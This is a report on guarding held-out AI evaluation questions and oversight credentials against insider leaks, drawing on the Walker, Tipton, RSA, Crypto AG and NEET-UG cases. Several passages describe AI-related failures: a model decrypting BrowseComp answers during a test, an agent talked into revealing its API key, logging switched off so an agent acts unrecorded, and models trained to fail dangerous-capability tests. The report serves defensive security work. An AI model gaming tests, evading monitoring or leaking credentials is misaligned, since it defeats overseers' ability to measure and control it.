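# Protecting held-out evaluation data and oversight keys against insider compromise

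## What has to stay secret, and from whom

AI developers and the organisations that check their work depend on a few secrets. Some are test questions, which measure a model's ability only if the model has not been trained on them. Others are the keys, passwords and accounts that people use to monitor an AI system, approve its actions and control who can use it. Outsiders try to steal both kinds, and most computer security is designed to stop them. It is harder to protect the secrets from an employee, contractor or supplier who already has access and discloses them for money, out of fear or by mistake.

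Suppose an evaluator, an organisation that tests other companies' models, keeps 500 private questions. A monitoring team at the developer whose model it tests has an account that can turn off activity logging for the company's AI agents. An employee of the evaluator is in debt, and a stranger offers her $50,000 for the questions. She photographs them on her screen over two evenings. If the photographs reach people who train models, the next score on the test may mean very little, and perhaps nobody will notice, because everyone expects a new model to do better than the last. If the test measures a dangerous ability, a developer with the questions could also train its model to fail them. Meanwhile, an engineer on the monitoring team receives a picture of his daughter's school and an instruction to turn logging off between two and four on Sunday morning. During those two hours, an agent or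 a person can act without leaving a record, and the engineer can blame the gap on maintenance.

### Test questions

A held-out item is a test question or task, with its answer, that an evaluator keeps from a model and its developers so that the score measures ability rather than prior exposure. Contamination is exposure to such material, in training or during the test, that makes the model's score misleading. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) treats the absence of contamination as a key assumption of model evaluation and notes that researchers keep finding violations of it.

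Even a partial leak can change how models rank. Suppose a model can really solve 40% of the evaluator's 500 questions but has memorised the answers to 100 of them. It gets those 100 right and 40% of the other 400, so it scores 260 out of 500, or 52%. That puts it ahead of a model that solves half the questions without leaked answers. In general, a model that recalls a fraction *f* of the items and has true ability *a* scores *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*. The leak inflates its score by *f*(1 − *a*), so weaker models gain more from a given leak.

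A similar reversal has happened with public tests. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four base models (models that have had only their first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after the answer. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test with their correct answers, though none of these were in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items unaided. But the researchers counted only near-verbatim reproduction, and a model can benefit from having seen an item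 without reproducing it.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure directly. Singh built 2,048 families of small database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers, where the right answer depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a baseline of about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Paraphrasing the tasks barely reduced the gain, and rebuilding them around a different but equivalent structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The tasks were artificial and the training was light, so the sizes of these gains will not carry over to other tests, but evaluators cannot count on rewording to make a leaked question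 usable again.

### Credentials

An oversight credential is a key, password or account that lets its holder run, change or switch off a check on an AI system, or approve an action the check guards. The monitoring engineer's account is one. Such accounts are especially dangerous when they also let the holder edit the logs, because the holder can then tamper with evidence of any damage they do. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer, did this in December 2020, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. He used his administrative access to download gigabytes of his employer's data, changed how long the company kept its logs, and renamed his sessions so that colleagues seemed responsible. He then joined the team repairing the breach while anonymously demanding 50 bitcoin from the company.

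Another kind of credential is the signing key, a secret key that its holder uses to compute a short code, called a digital signature, for a given file. No one without the key can compute the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key. If someone changes the file afterwards, the check fails. A developer can set up its systems to release a model to customers, or let a copy of its weights leave the company, only when the approval carries a valid signature. (Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.) A valid signature proves that someone used the key on that file, but not that the right person used it or did so willingly.

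Keys to models without safeguards, the filters and refusals that a developer adds to the public version, must also stay secret. Evaluators often need such access to test what a model can do without those restrictions. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to identify the account. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, sorts its data and credentials into four classes of sensitivity and puts API keys for public models in the second-lowest. Keys to unreleased models, or to models without their production safeguards, are one class higher. The highest class covers secrets such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

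Finally, some keys decrypt test sets. Only someone with the right key can read an encrypted test set, so the key has to be guarded instead of the questions. BrowseComp, a public test of web research, had encrypted answers, but its key was in public source code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the key there while taking the test, wrote a decryption program and opened all 1,266 answers.

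### What an organisation can take back

An organisation can replace a key and set its systems to reject the old one, but it cannot make anyone forget an evaluation question. This difference determines nearly everything else about how to protect keys and questions.

Replacing a key or a set of test items is called rotation, and rotating a key works only if the organisation also revokes the old one. In 2025 an xAI employee left an API key in a public code repository, and KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that it opened at least 60 private and specially trained models. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. Anyone who had copied it could have used it during those two months, although revoking it would have taken only a few minutes. Rotation stops the holder of an old key from doing anything more with it,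 but it doesn't restore deleted logs or bring back weights that someone has already exported.

Once someone has read a test question, nothing can make it secret again. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar point about the know-how behind AI systems, which it considers harder to protect than weights because a person can pass some of it on in a brief conversation or pick it up from a screen. Test questions are more compact than know-how, but they can leak in the same ways. Changing the encryption key does not help once someone has used the old one to read the file. The evaluator can only retire the exposed questions and write new ones, which takes experts' time and makes the new scores harder to compare with the old.

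Protecting keys therefore depends a good deal on how fast an organisation notices a leak and reacts, while questions have to be protected mostly before a leak, by keeping the number of readers small. One way is to divide the material into compartments and give people access only to the parts they need for their work. In a February post on its confidentiality measures, METR (2026) describes keeping other companies' secrets in strict silos. Only the researchers on a given evaluation can see what an unreleased model writes, and even inside METR they refer to the model by an animal codename. METR shares its own tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work. Those priorities may be sensible for METR, but an evaluator whose scores depend on hidden questions would have to give the questions higher priority.

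### Disclosure, misuse and loss of access

Information security traditionally distinguishes confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these to AI systems, where they mean that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with data or models, and systems work when people need them. For held-out questions and oversight credentials, the corresponding harms are disclosure, misuse and loss of access.

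Disclosure means that someone learns a secret they should not have, as when the evaluator's employee sells her photographs. Misuse means that someone uses a credential for a purpose the organisation did not authorise. The monitoring engineer does this without telling anyone his password, so a search for stolen files would find none. Loss of access means that the rightful holders can no longer use what they hold. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) cites the case of Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco who denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network.

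An organization can lose access to its own data without anyone acting maliciously. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier on Security) describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research split the decryption key for its 2025 election among three trustees. The system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could read the result and the association had to hold the vote again.

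The trustees were custodians, people entrusted with all or part of an organisation's secret. Each held a share, a piece of a divided key that is useless without enough of the others. A quorum rule requires any *t* of *n* custodians to act together before anyone can use the key, and the association had set both *t* and *n* at three. That guards against disclosure and misuse as well as a group of three can, but it makes each trustee a single point of failure for access, because losing one share is enough to lose the secret. Giving every trustee the whole key would have protected against loss but let any one of them disclose or misuse it. A quorum of two out of three, possible with a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, would survive one lost share and one corrupt trustee, but not two of either.

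### The people with access

From here on, an insider is anyone with authorised access, including contractors, evaluators and suppliers. The word is often used more narrowly. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reserve it for people who betray trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They note that the UK's authority for personnel security used a similar definition until 2023, when it switched to any person who has, or previously had, authorised access or knowledge, and they complain that this makes literally everyone an insider. The broader definition is useful here because an organisation has to decide who may read the questions before it knows who will turn out to be disloyal, and because a former employee still remembers what she read.

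The wide definition also covers people employed by other organizations. In April 2026 a small group from an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected testers. Fortune (2026), following Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the contractor did evaluation work and that the group used that member's credentials to get in. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment.

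Some insiders cause harm for a reward, and others do so under threat. Both are realistic risks, and the law firm Hogan Lovells includes bribes and extortion in its summary of RAND's catalogue of ways to steal model weights. The distinction matters because a coerced employee may badly want to report what is happening, if the employer offers a safe way to do it.

A captured insider serves the interests of an outside party or a superior instead of the duty that came with the access. For example, a manager at the evaluator who hopes for another contract might send the developer 50 of the 500 questions as "samples" and tell a junior colleague that this is normal, without anyone having been paid or threatened. The conditions for capture can arise openly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports that Epoch AI, which created the hidden mathematics test FrontierMath, disclosed OpenAI's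 funding of the test only after OpenAI had announced its performance on it. This shows that an evaluator can depend for money on a company whose models it tests, though not that anyone misused a question.

A careless insider can cause harm without meaning to. In March 2026 a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind an application whose login check had silently failed. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the API key it was using, and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR replaced the credentials. Because the researcher had no access to the two more sensitive classes, the attacker could reach only public models. This is a fair argument for limiting access even among people trusted to be honest.

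Sharp fits none of these descriptions, since he recruited himself. An insider's motive matters mostly for prevention. Fair treatment may keep one person honest but do nothing for another whose family is under threat. Limits on what any single person can open or switch off work against insiders with any of these motives.

An AI agent that runs on an employee's credentials can read, copy and send anything those credentials give access to, faster than the employee could and at any hour. Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat such agents as insiders in their own right, because an agent can also misuse its access.

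### Where encryption stops helping

Encryption protects the questions from people who lack the key, but not from an evaluator's employee who needs the key to check them. The software decrypts the questions for her whether she intends to correct a typo or photograph the screen. METR uses encryption that opens certain sensitive files only on authorised devices. This stops a thief who has an employee's password but is using his own laptop. An employee working on an authorised device can still open the files, and stronger encryption would not change that.

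Effective tools limit what an authorised person can do alone. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it. An employee with access to the device can use it to sign an approval but cannot copy the key. She could still sign the wrong approval, so organisations also require a quorum, meaning the device signs only when several custodians agree.

For test questions, the closest equivalent is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. According to SecurityWeek, data stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and the machine decrypts them only inside the enclave. An evaluator can therefore run its questions on a developer's computers without showing them to the developer's staff, provided it can confirm which software the enclave is running. It does this through attestation,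 a signed statement from the hardware. Hardware cannot keep the questions secret from the people who wrote them.

A canary is a unique marker that an organisation plants in secret material so that its later appearance elsewhere shows a leak. It does not prevent the leak. For example, an evaluator might give each of five reviewers a copy of the test in which one harmless number differs. If the third reviewer's number appears in a model's output, the evaluator has good reason to think that the third copy leaked, but still has to find out whether the reviewer sold it, handed it over under threat, or left a laptop open on a train.

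## Five secrets lost through one person, one store or one supplier

The best-documented cases of people giving away secrets in their care come from outside AI. Navies, lotteries and examination boards have guarded keys and questions against their own staff for much longer than AI developers have, and courts and commissions have recorded what went wrong in some of their failures. Four of the five cases below involve people or companies with legitimate access. In the other, outside attackers stole secrets from a company that kept too many of them in one place.

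### John Walker and the Navy's cipher keys

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in 1967. Cipher machines of that period scrambled each message according to a setting, and the Navy printed lists of the settings for each day. Anyone with the right list and a working copy of the machine could read the messages. Walker, who handled the lists as part of his job, photographed them, put the originals back and passed the film to his Soviet contacts.

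Changing the settings every day limits the damage from a single theft, but it did little against Walker, because the new lists kept arriving in the office where he worked. The spying continued after he retired from the Navy in 1976. By then he had recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who was still serving in naval communications, and he later brought in his brother and his son.

In a 2001 thesis, Major Laura Heath studied one of the systems Walker compromised, the broadcast that carried operational orders to ships at sea. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) includes the thesis abstract. Heath concluded that the system's design made it effectively impossible to detect or prevent a rogue insider. Far too many people had access to the keys, and the Navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory. An auditor who counted the key lists after Walker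 photographed them would have found every one in place. Heath also found that the Navy had split responsibility for security among many organisations, which left gaps between them.

Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI in 1984, and agents arrested him in May 1985, more than 17 years after his first sale. Nobody has reliably estimated the damage, but Vitaly Yurchenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected that summer, told American officials that the keys had let the KGB read more than a million messages.

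A month after the arrest, the Secretary of Defense appointed the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, under General Richard Stilwell. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), contained 63 recommendations. The commissioners did not tie any of them to a particular defendant, to avoid damaging the pending prosecutions, but they wrote that many addressed weaknesses apparent from the recent cases.

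One weakness was that the department no longer treated people who handled ciphers as a special group. Until 1975 it had formally authorised each of them and made them sign a statement of their responsibilities. The programme covered hundreds of thousands of people and seemed to achieve little, so the department dropped it. *Codes protected poorly, Pentagon panel warns* (Guidry, 1985) reported that by the time of the commission, the department formally monitored only people with access to nuclear weapons for trustworthiness and stability. The commission wanted to bring back a narrower version of the programme. But Walker had spied for about eight years under the original, so signed statements weren't enough.

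Background checks were failing because the department could not keep up with them. About 700,000 people held access that required a new investigation every five years, but the department completed only roughly 27,000 investigations a year, a rate at which checking everyone once would have taken 26 years. The Commission also found that in virtually every recent espionage case, a supervisor had known of conduct that might have exposed the spy if someone had recognised and reported it. The supervisors were less at fault than this suggests, because many people who never spied must also have drunk too much or spent beyond their means. Still, employees had no formal way to report a concern outside their own chain of command, and the Commission recommended creating one.

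The commission's recommendations closest to Walker's method were that nobody should normally be alone in an area where top-secret material was in use or stored, and that two people should be required to be present when anyone copied classified documents. The commission had more confidence in the polygraph, whose reliability critics questioned at the time, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Defense Dept., Adhering to Panel's Recommendation, Orders Security Inspection*.

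The rule most directly relevant to key lists is now called two-person integrity. According to the military training text *Two-Person Integrity*, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles keying material, the container must have two combination locks, and no one may have both combinations. It is less clear how far Walker's case led to this rule. In a comment under a post by Schneier (2005), a reader who had served in naval cryptology recalled that two-person control arrived after Walker's arrest. The timing is plausible, but a blog comment written 20 years later is weak evidence.

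### Eddie Tipton and the lottery's random numbers

Eddie Tipton was information security director at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for American state lotteries. He also wrote software that picked winning numbers. The secret was the result of a draw before it took place. According to court records cited in GGB News' *Lottery rigging case reaches Iowa Supreme Court*, Tipton planted modified code in the random number generator to make it produce certain numbers.

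A program of this kind applies a formula to a starting value, and its output is unpredictable as long as the starting value is. Tipton's code made the generator use a starting value he could work out in advance, but only on a few dates a year, and only if the draw also fell on the right weekday and after a certain hour. Players of Hot Lotto, one of the games, chose five numbers out of 39 and one out of 19, which gives 575,757 × 19 = 10,939,383 possible tickets. The code reduced these to a few hundred, which he and his friends could afford to buy. The winning numbers still looked random, so someone studying past results would have had little chance of noticing.

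The largest prize was a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot. Justice Appel dates the drawing to 29 December 2010 in the Iowa Supreme Court's opinion. Tipton never collected it. People acting for a trust tried to claim the money without saying who had bought the ticket, and the lottery refused to pay. In 2014 investigators released a shop's video of the purchase, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. A jury convicted him in 2015. An appeals judge quoted by Courthouse News called the evidence of tampering circumstantial but sufficient for the jury's verdict.

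By then the fraud was about ten years old. Dale Culler, a ticket buyer, sued the association on behalf of other players. His *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017) alleges that the association held rigged draws from 2005 to about 2013. *Supreme Court overturns rigging conviction* (GGB News) reports that Tipton pleaded guilty to rigging one of those draws, for a $2 million Wisconsin jackpot in 2007. The winners of the earlier prizes were friends and relatives who came forward in the usual way, so nobody had a reason to investigate them.

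The delay also helped Tipton in court, where the Iowa Supreme Court threw out his 2015 conviction because the authorities had taken too long to investigate (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). The ruling made little practical difference because Tipton had already agreed to a plea deal covering several states. The Gazette reported that the deal exposed him to up to 25 years in prison and required him to repay the states. A judge imposed the 25 years in August 2017, and the lotteries replaced Hot Lotto with another game that October.

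Tipton was dangerous because he both wrote the program and was responsible for its security. An evaluator that picks 500 questions at random from a larger pool for each test should avoid giving one person both jobs. Whoever writes the selection program might be able to tell a developer in advance which 500 will come up.

### RSA and its store of token seeds

RSA, a security company owned by EMC, sold small devices called SecurID tokens that display a new number every minute or so. An employee logging in from home types the current number, usually together with a personal code. Each token contains a secret value, its seed, and calculates the number from the seed and the time. The employer's server has the same seed and makes the same calculation. Ullrich (2011) pointed out in *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens* that the numbers can't be truly random, because the server has to produce the same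 ones as the token. Anyone who has the seed can therefore calculate them too.

RSA made SecurID tokens and kept seed records for its customers. In March 2011 it announced that attackers had taken information related to SecurID. According to CIO Insight's *After Lockheed Martin Hack, RSA to Replace SecurID Tokens* (2011), they got in with a deceptive email that exploited an unknown flaw in Adobe software. RSA did not publish exactly what they had taken. Ullrich inferred that it was enough to predict the number on a particular token, and perhaps to tell which customer had it.

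RSA noticed quickly compared with Walker's employers, but its customers spent almost three months unsure whether their tokens were still safe. In May, attackers broke into the network of Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, and on 2 June RSA confirmed that they had used the information stolen in March. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) quotes the letter in which RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, admitted this. RSA then offered to replace tokens for customers it considered at high risk.

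About 40 million tokens were in use at the time, according to Treasury & Risk's *RSA to replace security tokens after data breach* (2011). Lockheed alone replaced 45,000, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Schwartz (2011), in *RSA SecurID breach cost $66 million*, put EMC's spending on the breach at $66 million for April to June, not counting the first weeks after the attack. The money paid for new tokens and monitoring customers' transactions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*. The figure excludes the time customers spent handing out tokens and answering worried staff's questions.

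The attack did not require a disloyal employee, but anyone at RSA with access to the same records could have done as much damage, as could anyone who bribed or threatened such a person. A store of this kind is a single point of failure for every customer. Similarly, a single signing key stolen from Microsoft later gave attackers access to many organisations' email.

Customers could have generated the seeds themselves. A reader commenting under a post by Schneier (2011) said that some other makers already sold blank tokens with a device for programming them, so the maker never had the seeds. However, many customers are worse at security than a specialist company. Suppose, for illustration, that RSA serves 1,000 customers and has a 1% chance each year of losing all their seeds, while a customer that keeps its own has a 2% chance of losing them. An average of 10 customers a year would be exposed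 with the central store and 20 with separate stores. But a loss from the central store would expose all 1,000 at once, and no maker could then supply enough new tokens. With separate stores that would practically never happen, unless the customers all made the same mistake.

### Crypto AG, a supplier that belonged to the eavesdroppers

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, helped spy on its customers, whereas the supplier in the previous case was a victim. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million. The two services made sure that the machines had weaknesses they could exploit, and for decades they read the diplomatic and military messages of governments that bought them. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the story in February 2020, drawing on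 an internal CIA history.

Crypto AG's customers could lose their secrets even if they guarded their keys perfectly, because the weakness was in the machine. A foreign ministry could change its keys on schedule, lock them in a safe and let no official near them alone, and anyone who knew about the weakness could still recover its messages. The company acted as an insider for its hidden owners, though most of its employees did not know about the weakness.

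This also affected honest employees. One engineer, Peter Frutiger, went to Damascus to deal with Syria's complaints about its machines and apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. The Post reported that the chief executive, who knew who owned the company, fired him in 1977 after the Americans complained that they could no longer read Syria's messages. Telling employees to take concerns to a manager doesn't help when the manager is involved in the compromise.

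Suspicions became public long before proof did. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement. Germany sold its share in 1993, apparently because it found the risk of exposure too great. The CIA stayed involved until 2018. In November 2020 a Swiss parliamentary oversight committee reported that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. By then the Swiss government had suspended export licences for one of the company's successors.

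Nobody can say how much this harmed the customers, and the CIA regarded the operation as a great success. Anyone who depends on one supplier for a security device could be exposed in a similar way, including an evaluator who keeps all its test keys in hardware security modules from one manufacturer. Even if the custodians follow every rule, they cannot easily check whether the device does what its maker claims.

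### India's medical entrance examination

The nearest match to a held-out test is an examination paper. The people who write, check, print, transport and store it could sell it before candidates open it. The National Testing Agency (NTA) runs NEET-UG, India's national entrance examination for undergraduate medical courses. More than two million people sat it on 5 May 2024, and a few of them had seen the questions beforehand.

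India's federal police agency, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), traced the 2024 leak to a school in Hazaribagh, in Jharkhand state. The papers reached the school in sealed trunks on the morning of the exam. According to the CBI, the principal and vice-principal, who were in charge of the exam there, let a man into the room where the trunks were. He opened one with tools, photographed the paper and closed the trunk again. A group of medical students worked out the answers, and the gang passed them to paying candidates in several places, including Patna in neighbouring Bihar.

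Patna police opened a case that same day, but it took much longer to establish how far the questions had spread, and the courts' response depended on that. In its August 2024 judgment, the Supreme Court accepted that the paper had leaked in Hazaribagh and Patna. The CBI had told it that about 155 students appeared to have benefited. The judges found no evidence that the leak had compromised the examination as a whole and declined to order a retest for everyone. But they criticised the NTA's security and asked a committee under K. Radhakrishnan, a former head of India's space agency, to propose changes. A law with prison terms of up to ten years for leaking examination papers had come into force that June.

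It happened again two years later, on a much larger scale. According to Hindustan Times' *NEET paper leak traced back to NTA insider, CBI tells court* (2026), 2.27 million candidates sat the 2026 exam, and by 29 April, four days before the exam, people were sharing a file of 500 to 600 questions on the messaging service Telegram. The CBI told a Delhi court that 180 of them were "precisely identical" to questions in the real paper, which has 180 in total. The other questions may have helped the sellers pass off the file as a "guess paper", a collection of likely questions that coaching businesses sell legally.

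One father allegedly agreed to pay ₹10 lakh (a million rupees) for his son's copy if at least 150 questions matched. A dishonest AI developer could make a similar deal with an evaluator's employee, paying only if the model's score rose.

A teacher then emailed screenshots of suspicious questions to the NTA, according to NDTV's *NEET UG 2026 Paper Leak Scandal* (2026). The government cancelled the examination on 12 May, nine days after it took place, and scheduled another for 21 June. Millions of candidates, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong, had to prepare again. NDTV also reported the Supreme Court's complaint that the NTA appeared not to have learnt any lesson. In August the court was still hearing petitions to reform the agency, according to LiveLaw's *NEET-UG Leak* (2026).

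This time the leak allegedly began with experts who prepared the paper. In August the CBI charged 13 people, including subject experts who had worked for the NTA, according to The New Indian Express' *NTA experts turned conspirators* (2026). Deshbandhu's *NEET-UG 2026 पेपर लीक* (2026) reported that the CBI accused three of them, specialists in botany, chemistry and physics, of abusing their positions while setting and reviewing the paper. The CBI alleges that brokers and coaching operators then sold the questions on to candidates, as Open Magazine's *CBI Cracks NEET-UG 2026 Paper Leak* (2026) describes.

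No court has yet tested these charges. In May the CBI said it wanted to identify NTA officials involved in the leak, but the further charges it filed in October added one private individual and no NTA or government official, according to Hindustan Times' *No govt, NTA official named as CBI files supplementary chargesheet* (2026). Under the broad definition of an insider, the absence of officials matters less than the headline suggests, because an outside specialist who sets questions knows them as well as any official does.

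If the charges are right, better locks on the trunks would not have prevented the 2026 leak, because the questions got out before anyone packed them. Dividing the paper by subject would not have been enough either, since the sellers allegedly had a source in each of three subjects. An evaluator can make the same mistake by protecting the computers that run its test while freelance question writers keep drafts on their own laptops.

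### One control for each case

The table gives, for each case, one control that would have interrupted what happened. For NEET-UG it covers the 2024 leak.

| Case | Secret | Single point of failure | Time before discovery | Known cost | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Daily cipher settings | Any specialist who could be alone with a key list | More than 17 years | Navy messages readable by the Soviet Union; no reliable figure | Two people present whenever anyone handles a key list |
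| Tipton | Lottery results before the draw | The security director who wrote the software | About ten years | Prizes in several states, lawsuits | Someone else reviews the code, builds the program and installs it |
| RSA | Token seeds | The supplier's central records | Probably weeks | $66 million in one quarter, plus customers' costs | Customers generate their own seeds |
| Crypto AG | Governments' messages | The supplier | Decades | Unknown | Encrypt everything a second time with a product from an unrelated maker |
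| NEET-UG 2024 | Examination paper | Staff in charge of one test centre | Hours, though the extent took weeks to establish | About 155 candidates with an unfair advantage, a national investigation | Send the paper encrypted and release the key shortly before the start |

The rules in the last column are easy to overrate. The Navy already had one much like the rule in the table, requiring two witnesses to sign whenever someone destroyed top-secret documents, but the Commission found that many parts of the department neither followed nor enforced it. Even if everyone had obeyed it, Walker could have photographed a list the week before he burned it in front of the witnesses. The rule in the table also covers handling, so he would have needed an accomplice or an inattentive colleague from the start. He did eventually recruit a friend, a brother and a son. Requiring two people helps much less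 when one of them can choose the other, or when they report to the same boss. In the 2022 theft from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, attackers gained a majority of nine keys largely because one company held four of them.

An independent laboratory had also certified the lottery's generators, but this did not stop Tipton. A tester can run a program a million times on an ordinary day and miss code that misbehaves on only three dates a year. To catch it, a reviewer has to read the code, build the program from it and confirm that the machine is running that build at the draw. The review would have been worth little if Tipton had done the last two steps himself.

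At the school in Hazaribagh, the rules already required sealed trunks in a guarded room, but the people responsible for enforcing them let the thief in. Encryption would have been better because the principal could not have given anyone access to questions he could not read himself. However, whoever held the decryption key could still have leaked them, and encryption would have done nothing about the question setters charged in 2026. To guard against leaks by setters, the NTA would have needed a large pool of questions from many writers and a random selection made late enough that no writer knew what would appear.

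The control was available for RSA, but nothing required the company to offer it or its customers to ask for it. The control for Crypto AG works only if the second maker is honest. In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that another Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, had also sold manipulated devices, so a government that bought from both companies as a precaution could still have received manipulated devices from each.

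A more general reason for caution is that we know about these five cases because somebody discovered them, often by luck. Walker had quarrelled with his former wife. Tipton's associates tried to collect a jackpot without explaining where the ticket came from. The NEET questions reached so many candidates that somebody was bound to complain. If an evaluator's employee sold 500 questions to a single developer, there would be no candidates to complain, and the buyer would have good reason to keep quiet.

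Known leaks can be a misleading sample. Suppose that in 10 leaks the secret spreads widely, and in 40 it goes to a single buyer. If investigators find 80% of the first kind and 5% of the second, they will have eight widespread leaks and two single-buyer leaks to study. They might conclude that most leaks spread widely and come to light, although 38 of the 50 did neither. A collection of known failures also leaves out the organisations that let people work alone with their secrets for decades and never had a theft, so nobody can work out from these cases how much a second person or a second supplier lowers the risk.

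## Finding out who can reach each secret, and dividing access

An evaluator cannot know which of its employees would sell its questions, so it starts by finding out who has access. It lists its secrets, every copy of them, and everyone who can read, use or change each copy, or give that access to someone else. It then removes the access that people don't need for their work and divides the rest so that nobody has all of it. People change jobs and files get copied, so it has to repeat these steps on a schedule.

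### Listing the secrets and their copies

The four classes of data and credentials that METR published in August 2026 are a good start for such a list.

| Class | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has made public | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | API keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include a model's hidden reasoning | API keys for unreleased models, for hidden reasoning, or for models without safeguards |
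| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

Putting data and keys in the same row makes sense because anyone with a key to an unreleased model can produce as much output from it as they like. Locking up old transcripts would achieve little if the key were in a shared folder. METR calls the scheme simplified. For example, METR puts an otherwise public model in the third class if its own copy has the safeguards turned off.

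These classes mostly cover secrets that AI companies entrust to METR. An evaluator would have to add to them its own hidden questions and their decryption keys, and any account that can switch off monitoring, edit logs or grant access. It would be hard to justify putting any of these below the strictest class.

The evaluator then looks for copies of each secret. The evaluator with 500 questions has a master file, but also drafts on the question writers' laptops, reviewers' comments that quote the questions, a nightly backup and a list of answers inside the grading program. Transcripts of earlier tests are easy to overlook. Each one includes the question the model was answering, so a folder of transcripts from one complete run contains the whole test.

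If a file is encrypted, the list needs an entry for the key as well. BrowseComp's key was in its public code, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that a second copy of the encrypted answers was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Guarding the original file more carefully would not have protected that copy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company flagged 11 answers that a group of Claude agents had reached by unintended routes. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the model's score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

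A store can also contain data that its owners never meant to put there. Some outputs from the sensitive class had accidentally ended up in METR's database of transcripts from public models. In May 2026 an independent security researcher told METR that a bug in its public transcript viewer made the database's unpublished contents accessible. METR found no sign that attackers, who had been probing its systems at the time, had used the bug. An inventory based on database labels would have put this database in the wrong class, so it is safer to search each store for codenames or distinctive phrases from the questions.

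People can also learn a secret without opening a file. METR warns its staff about calendar entries, whose titles appear on the displays outside meeting rooms, and about rooms with poor soundproofing.

### Counting the people

Suppose the sharing settings for the evaluator's question folder list 12 people, but 19 can reach the questions. The other seven are three administrators who could add themselves to the list, two people who run the backups, a contractor who maintains the software that gives the test to models, and a help desk worker who can reset a reader's password and log in as that reader.

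Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 2% chance per year of leaking the questions, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks them in a year is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 21.5% for 12 people and 31.9% for 19. Nobody has measured the true figure, and it surely differs between people. But at any low probability per person, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people, so leaving seven people off the list is a serious mistake.

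For each secret, the evaluator should list who can read it, use it, change it and grant access to it, and note what each person can do, because these are often different people. An engineer may be able to sign approvals with a key that she cannot copy. An administrator who has never opened the questions can give himself permission to read them. The list should also include anyone who can change the grading program, since they can make it save the questions somewhere else.

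Outside evaluators belong on a developer's list too. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and internal tools. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's terms, which allow the assessors to receive source code, evaluation data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. These arrangements may make AI development safer, but they increase the number of people who can reach the developer's secrets. They can also expose the evaluator's secrets. If a visiting evaluator opens her employer's held-out questions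 on a laptop issued by the developer, the developer's administrators may be able to read them.

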